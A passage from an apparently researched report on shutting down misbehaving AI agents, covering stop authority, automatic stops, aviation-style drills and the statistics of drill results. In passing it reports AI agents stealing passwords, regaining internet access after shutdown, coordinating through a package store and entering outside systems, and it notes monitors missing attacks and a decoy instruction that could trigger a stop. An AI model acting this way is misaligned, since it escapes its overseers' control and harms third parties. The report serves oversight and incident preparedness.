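Requiring two people to approve every stop would make misuse harder, but it would bring back the delay that Ines faced when the head of research was asleep. At $50 million of damage an hour, waiting ten minutes for a second person would add more than $8 million in damage. The requirement should depend on who would suffer from a needless stop. One responder should be able to halt any of the company's own test runs, since the worst result is lost research. Cutting off 200 hospitals could reasonably require two people to approve it, as long as both are on duty and one can make a partial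 stop alone.

### When software should stop the system first

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a switch that, unlike MuleSoft's and Okta's, automatically stops agents when they keep processing the same record. This repetition can happen five or more times a day and increases the customer's bill. ServiceNow can automate the stop because repetition is easy to count and halting a repeated task does little harm. OpenAI has a more ambitious goal, which Axios quotes as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

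The case for automatic stopping is strongest when a pause is cheap. In the earlier example, pausing all 1,089 runs that the monitor flagged would cost about $109 million, at $100,000 each. If a person spent ten minutes checking each alert first, and always judged correctly, the company would avoid 999 needless pauses and save about $100 million. But the 90 dangerous runs would do another $750 million of damage during the checks. If each pause cost $2 million instead, the checks would save about $2 billion, far more than the damage done during the delay.

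An automatic stop can't respond to danger that the monitor misses. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic's monitoring faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It never caught half of them, and it caught only eight in all ten runs. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the monitor may do better against ordinary misbehaviour. But staff who expect the software to act might become less watchful. People need to keep their own stop control and the authority to use it when no alarm has sounded.

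An attacker could also trigger an automatic stop deliberately. Someone who learned what the monitor looks for could plant a suspicious instruction in a document so that the software shuts down a hospital's agent when the agent reads it. That is a good reason to limit automatic stops to one agent or run, and to let a person decide whether to shut down the whole hospital service.

An automatic parachute opener acts only after the jumper has had nearly the whole fall to open a parachute. This works because the opener can measure how far away the ground is. OpenAI's planned automatic stop also gives people the first chance to act, but an AI company usually can't tell how long it has before agents do something irreversible. In a company's own test runs, the software should therefore pause the run first, and a person should then decide whether to widen the stop or let the run continue.

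## What drills and training change

When software pauses a run, somebody still has to decide whether to widen the stop or let the work continue, often at night and with little evidence. Practice should make people better at this. In the American nuclear study, all the crews coped with a misleading gauge they had trained for, but none met the target in an emergency they had practised only in a different form. Airline research, however, suggests that people can rehearse an emergency for years and still handle it badly when it comes without warning.

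### Pilots who know what is coming

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies such as stalls and engine failures in a simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes how the NASA psychologist Casner and the airline pilots Geven and Williams tested this training. They gave eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies that matched the ones in their training, and all eighteen responded correctly. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met before, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

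The pilots knew the right responses but had trouble recognising when to use them. Geven argues that people have to learn this skill too. Ordinary drills leave it out, since everyone knows what is about to happen and when. If Ines's company booked a shutdown exercise for two o'clock on Tuesday and told her it would involve a stolen password, she would learn which buttons to press. She wouldn't practise waking up, reading an alert she half expects to be false, and working out that someone has stolen a password.

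*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether varied, unpredictable practice helps pilots handle surprises. Twenty airline pilots practised dealing with a failed engine or a faulty rudder in a simulated light aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. They flew 14 short runs, about half an hour altogether. Ten of them knew before each run what would fail, and flew several similar runs in a row. The other ten were told at first only that something would go wrong, and the fault, its timing and the wind kept changing. After the first run of each pair, they learned what the fault was and how to respond to it.

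Everyone then took a surprise test at a different airport with a short runway. The right engine lost more than half its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect.

| Result of the surprise test | Pilots with varied practice | Pilots with predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 | 2 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |

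With ten pilots in each group, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent after varied practice, and from about 3 to 56 per cent after predictable practice. But chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the groups.

During practice, the pilots who trained on varied runs had looked worse because they took longer to name the faults. A company that judged its training by how smoothly the drills went would have picked the wrong method. In the test, the varied-run pilots were still no quicker to name the engine fault, but they flew the aircraft better, using less power as it slowed for the landing. Three pilots in the other group added power when they began to lose control, which made things worse.

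Varied practice didn't prepare pilots for every surprise. In a separate test, the airspeed display began to read too low, a fault nobody had practised, and the groups did not differ significantly. Ines could likewise get better at spotting stolen passwords in many forms without getting better at recognising agents that are copying a model's weights. Her company's drills would have to vary the kind of incident as well as the details.

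### A first action that suits many causes

No set of drills can cover every emergency. In a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that "if-then" checklists will increasingly fall short because an advanced aircraft can get into more states than anyone could list. Checklists for AI agents are even harder to write. Few people would have thought to include, for example, agents leaving one another notes in a store of software packages.

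People can be trained to take a first action that makes sense whatever the cause. *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions* (Gillen, 2016) examined this kind of training with airline crews in a simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crews used a set of callouts: bring the nose to the horizon, set the power to 80 per cent, level the wings, analyse what is wrong, then decide. *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018) describes another simple technique, which the Dutch research centre NLR and the airline KLM developed for Europe's aviation safety agency.

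Pilots following the callouts steady the aircraft before diagnosing the problem. The equivalent for Ines would be to freeze the agents and cut their network access before reading the logs. Knight Capital's staff instead looked for the fault while the system kept trading. The routine works only if the first action is safe in nearly every case, as a pause usually is on a company's own test run. It would be a bad habit to bring to a service that sorts scans for 200 hospitals, where a pause could be unsafe.

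### Whether the training lasts

Landman and colleagues tested their pilots soon after the practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted until a real emergency. Studies of anaesthetists are more encouraging. Boet and colleagues (2011) had 38 of them practise opening an airway through the front of the neck, a last resort for getting oxygen into a patient. After one simulator session they were faster and made fewer mistakes, and they kept the improvement when the researchers retested them six months or a year later.

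Simulator practice can also improve how trainees care for patients. Bruppacher and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 20 trainees to either a simulator session or a seminar on taking patients off the heart-lung machine after surgery. The simulator group did better with real patients and was still doing better five weeks later.

Both studies concern procedures with known steps, and the trainees in the operating theatre knew what they were about to do. Neither shows that practice helps people recognise an unannounced emergency, which the 747 pilots had difficulty doing. An AI company may also replace its stop control several times a year, and remembering how to use the old one would not help. It would be sensible to hold drills after every change to the control, as well as at regular intervals.

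### Breaking live software on purpose

Software companies rehearse failures on systems that people are using. Since 2006, Google has run disaster-recovery tests in which it deliberately causes failures and staff have to respond. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random, during working hours so that engineers are there to deal with any trouble. This gives engineers a strong reason to build services that keep running when a server fails. Chaos Monkey tests the software more than the people, because nobody has to do anything if the service is well built.

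*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes a test that went wrong. The engineers blocked access to one of a hundred databases to find out what depended on it. Within minutes, staff and customers lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test at once, but their attempt to reverse the change failed because they had never tried it in a safe environment. They took about an hour to restore access by other means. An AI company should try out the stop and the restart on something unimportant before its first drill.

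These companies mostly practise restoring services, but a dangerous AI system may have to stay off. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders rebuilt Artifactory within hours, but agents were soon using it to reach the internet again. Responders who have spent years keeping services running may need separate practice at keeping a system shut down.

### The safety drills that OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, included safety drills, recommended at least once a year, to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. The company wanted to work out in advance what its default response should be and how to test that response against the pressures of its business and culture. An internal Safety Advisory Group would call for the drills, but OpenAI's leaders would make the final decision, and its board could overrule them.

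OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the result of any such drill. Even its own staff could find it hard to tell which promises the company had kept. In Obsolete's article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former employee said that information about safety procedures was "very siloed". This is one person's experience of safety procedures in general.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its *Preparedness Framework* with a new version, whose list of changes includes "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it was moving to a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they worked.

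Red-teaming is worth doing, but it doesn't replace a drill. It can show that a monitor misses an attack or that an agent can get out of its sandbox, but not whether the person on call will wake up, believe the alert and stop the run. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had a true alarm and still advised letting the test continue. A drill with similar evidence might have exposed that weakness a year earlier. OpenAI also needed red-teaming, because it wasn't running its monitors of agents' reasoning on those tests, and red-teaming was likelier than a drill to reveal that gap.

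By May 2026 OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, described in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under the plan, staff judge how serious an incident is, notify the right teams, contain the problem and investigate the cause. The framework counts the inability to shut down a model as a form of loss of control, and it commits the company to reviewing the framework at least once a year. But it doesn't mention practising a shutdown, and a review of documents wouldn't reveal, for example, that responders can't find every copy of a model.

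After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was investing in software that would continuously test its research systems against simulated attacks. Its August post describing this work does not mention drills for responders. OpenAI could add them with little extra work by having some of the simulated attacks send a real page to the on-call staff, which would test the people as well as the barriers.

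### Exercises around a table

Other organisations rehearse AI emergencies by talking them through. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, has a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system deployed in a high-stakes setting. The research organisation RAND has run exercises in which participants play senior US officials during an attack by AI agents, without knowing at first who or what is behind it.

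Such exercises are inexpensive, and they can include executives and officials, who seldom take part in night-time drills. They can reveal that two people each think the other has the authority to stop a system, but they are a poor guide to how long stopping it takes. A player can say "we shut it down" in two seconds, while OpenAI's shutdown in July took ten days. Whoever runs the exercise should ask which control the player would use, who has the password, and how the player would know that every copy was off.

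### A drill for an AI lab

A more demanding drill would use the company's real controls on a real run of little value. Suppose Ines's company sets aside test runs that cost $20,000 each, manages them like any other run, and tells only two organisers which ones they are. One night, without warning Ines, the organisers start a script that imitates an agent using a password it has found to get into the file server. They should use an ordinary script rather than a capable model, which might do something they hadn't planned. Ines is authorised in writing to stop any test run.

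| Step | What the organisers arrange | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | The alert arrives among the night's ordinary false alarms | When Ines opens it |
| Diagnose it | The logs fit a theft, but also a colleague's careless mistake | When she finds out how many agents are involved |
| Decide to stop | Nothing in the logs settles the matter | What she decides, and when |
| Have the authority | An engineer who is in on the drill phones to say the alert is false | Whether she still decides for herself |
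| Work the control | She has to use the real stop control | When the run stops, and any wrong commands |
| Confirm that every copy has stopped | A second copy is running on other machines | When she finds it |
| Keep the system stopped | The scheduling software tries to restart the run an hour later | Whether it succeeds |

Software should start the timer when the script first uses the password. The organisers should also decide beforehand what would be a good response to the evidence Ines will have. Otherwise they may mark her down for stopping a run that turned out to be harmless, even though the drill was meant to test whether she would stop on a modest chance of danger.

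Some of the planted alerts should be false alarms that Ines can clear up in a few minutes by reading the logs. Otherwise, she would learn that every planted alert calls for a stop, and the company would find out only that she can follow a pattern. Most of these shorter tests can end as soon as she decides.

Planted alerts may also improve Ines's response to real ones. Suppose she gets 100 alerts a month, 8 of them real. If the organisers add 20 more, half of which justify a stop, the share worth acting on rises from 8 to 15 per cent. In the experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most people responded to about the same share of alerts as were real. If Ines does the same, she will respond to nearly twice as large a share of her alerts. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI responders, and the extra alerts could also wear her out.

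The drill should extend beyond the company's own network. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, and into a user's account at another service. In some drills, the logs should show an agent connecting to an outside company, so that Ines has to find out whom to warn. The organisers can answer her call as that company. They also need an agreed phrase that means "this is not a drill", in case a real alert arrives during the drill.

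Sixty of these drills would use $1.2 million of computing, less than the $2 million cost of one needless stop in the earlier example. If a year of drills raised the chance of a successful shutdown from 70 to 90 per cent, with $500 million of avoidable damage at stake, they would reduce the expected damage in a real emergency by $100 million. They would therefore cover their computing cost if the chance of such an emergency that year was above 1.2 per cent. The 20-point improvement is a guess, and only the recorded results of drills could give a better figure.

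### What a run of successful drills proves

Suppose the company defines success as stopping every copy within 30 minutes, and its responders succeed in every drill. This doesn't mean that they never fail. If they fail at a true rate f, the chance that they get through n independent drills without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

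f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Drills without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 20 | 14% | 1 year 8 months |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 years |

Sixty drills without a failure support a claim that responders fail less than 5 per cent of the time. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, the chance of sixty successes in a row would be less than one in twenty. A single failure in the sixty would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to almost 8 per cent, and the company would need 93 drills in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 5 per cent.

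Five years is too long to wait, because by then the models, the controls and most of the staff will have changed. A company with five on-call teams could drill each team monthly and complete sixty drills in a year. But the result would be an average across the teams, and could hide one that fails often. A team that passes all twelve of its drills could still have a failure rate of 22 per cent.

The first drills will probably fail, but each failure can show the company what to fix. If nobody can find the AI's second running copy in the third drill, the company can build a list of running copies before the fourth. It can then reasonably restart its count of clean drills, because the earlier results came from a system that has since changed. But a company that restarts the count after every failure without fixing anything will eventually get sixty clean drills in a row by luck. Companies should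 therefore publish every attempt and what they changed between attempts.

A company can learn more quickly from recording how long each drill takes than from counting failures. If conditions stay the same, every drill is equally likely to be the slowest, so after 19 drills there is a 1 in 20 chance that the twentieth will take longer than all of them. Suppose the slowest of the 19 took 50 minutes. Agents can steal a set of passwords in 29 minutes, as OpenAI's did on July 11, so the company would know that it needs an automatic pause without waiting for sixty results.

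### The pressure that drills leave out

This arithmetic holds only if a real emergency is like the drills. A run that costs $20,000 has no customers and no launch date, and nobody's reputation depends on it. Ines knows that stopping it will, at worst, slightly annoy a colleague. Sixty clean drills of this kind are very weak evidence that she would stop the company's most important model while customers were using it.

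The company could rehearse that stop too. If its flagship model earns $50 million a day, switching it off for ten minutes would cost about $350,000 in sales. A planned stop at a quiet hour would show whether the control works, how many copies the list has missed, and whether customers' software can handle the outage. But it wouldn't test whether people would overrule others to stop the model, because the leaders would have agreed to the drill weeks before.

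An organiser playing an angry executive on the phone would restore some of the pressure. But Ines may suspect the call is part of a drill, and she knows an actor can't hold back her promotion. The executives are harder to test than she is. A drill can show whether they answer the phone at three in the morning, but not what they would say if a rival were about to release a better model. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is better evidence of what leaders do when stopping is expensive, although its leaders were applying a rule they had written, in the weeks after a public embarrassment.

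A company could go further and, once a year, plant its false evidence in a run that a research team needs. The team would lose a night's work worth perhaps $2 million, its complaints would be genuine, and Ines would find out whether her managers supported her. This would be a much better test, but a company running one a year would need sixty years to complete sixty. Companies will therefore have to learn about this pressure mostly from real alerts on valuable runs, by recording who wanted to stop, who argued against it and how long the argument lasted.
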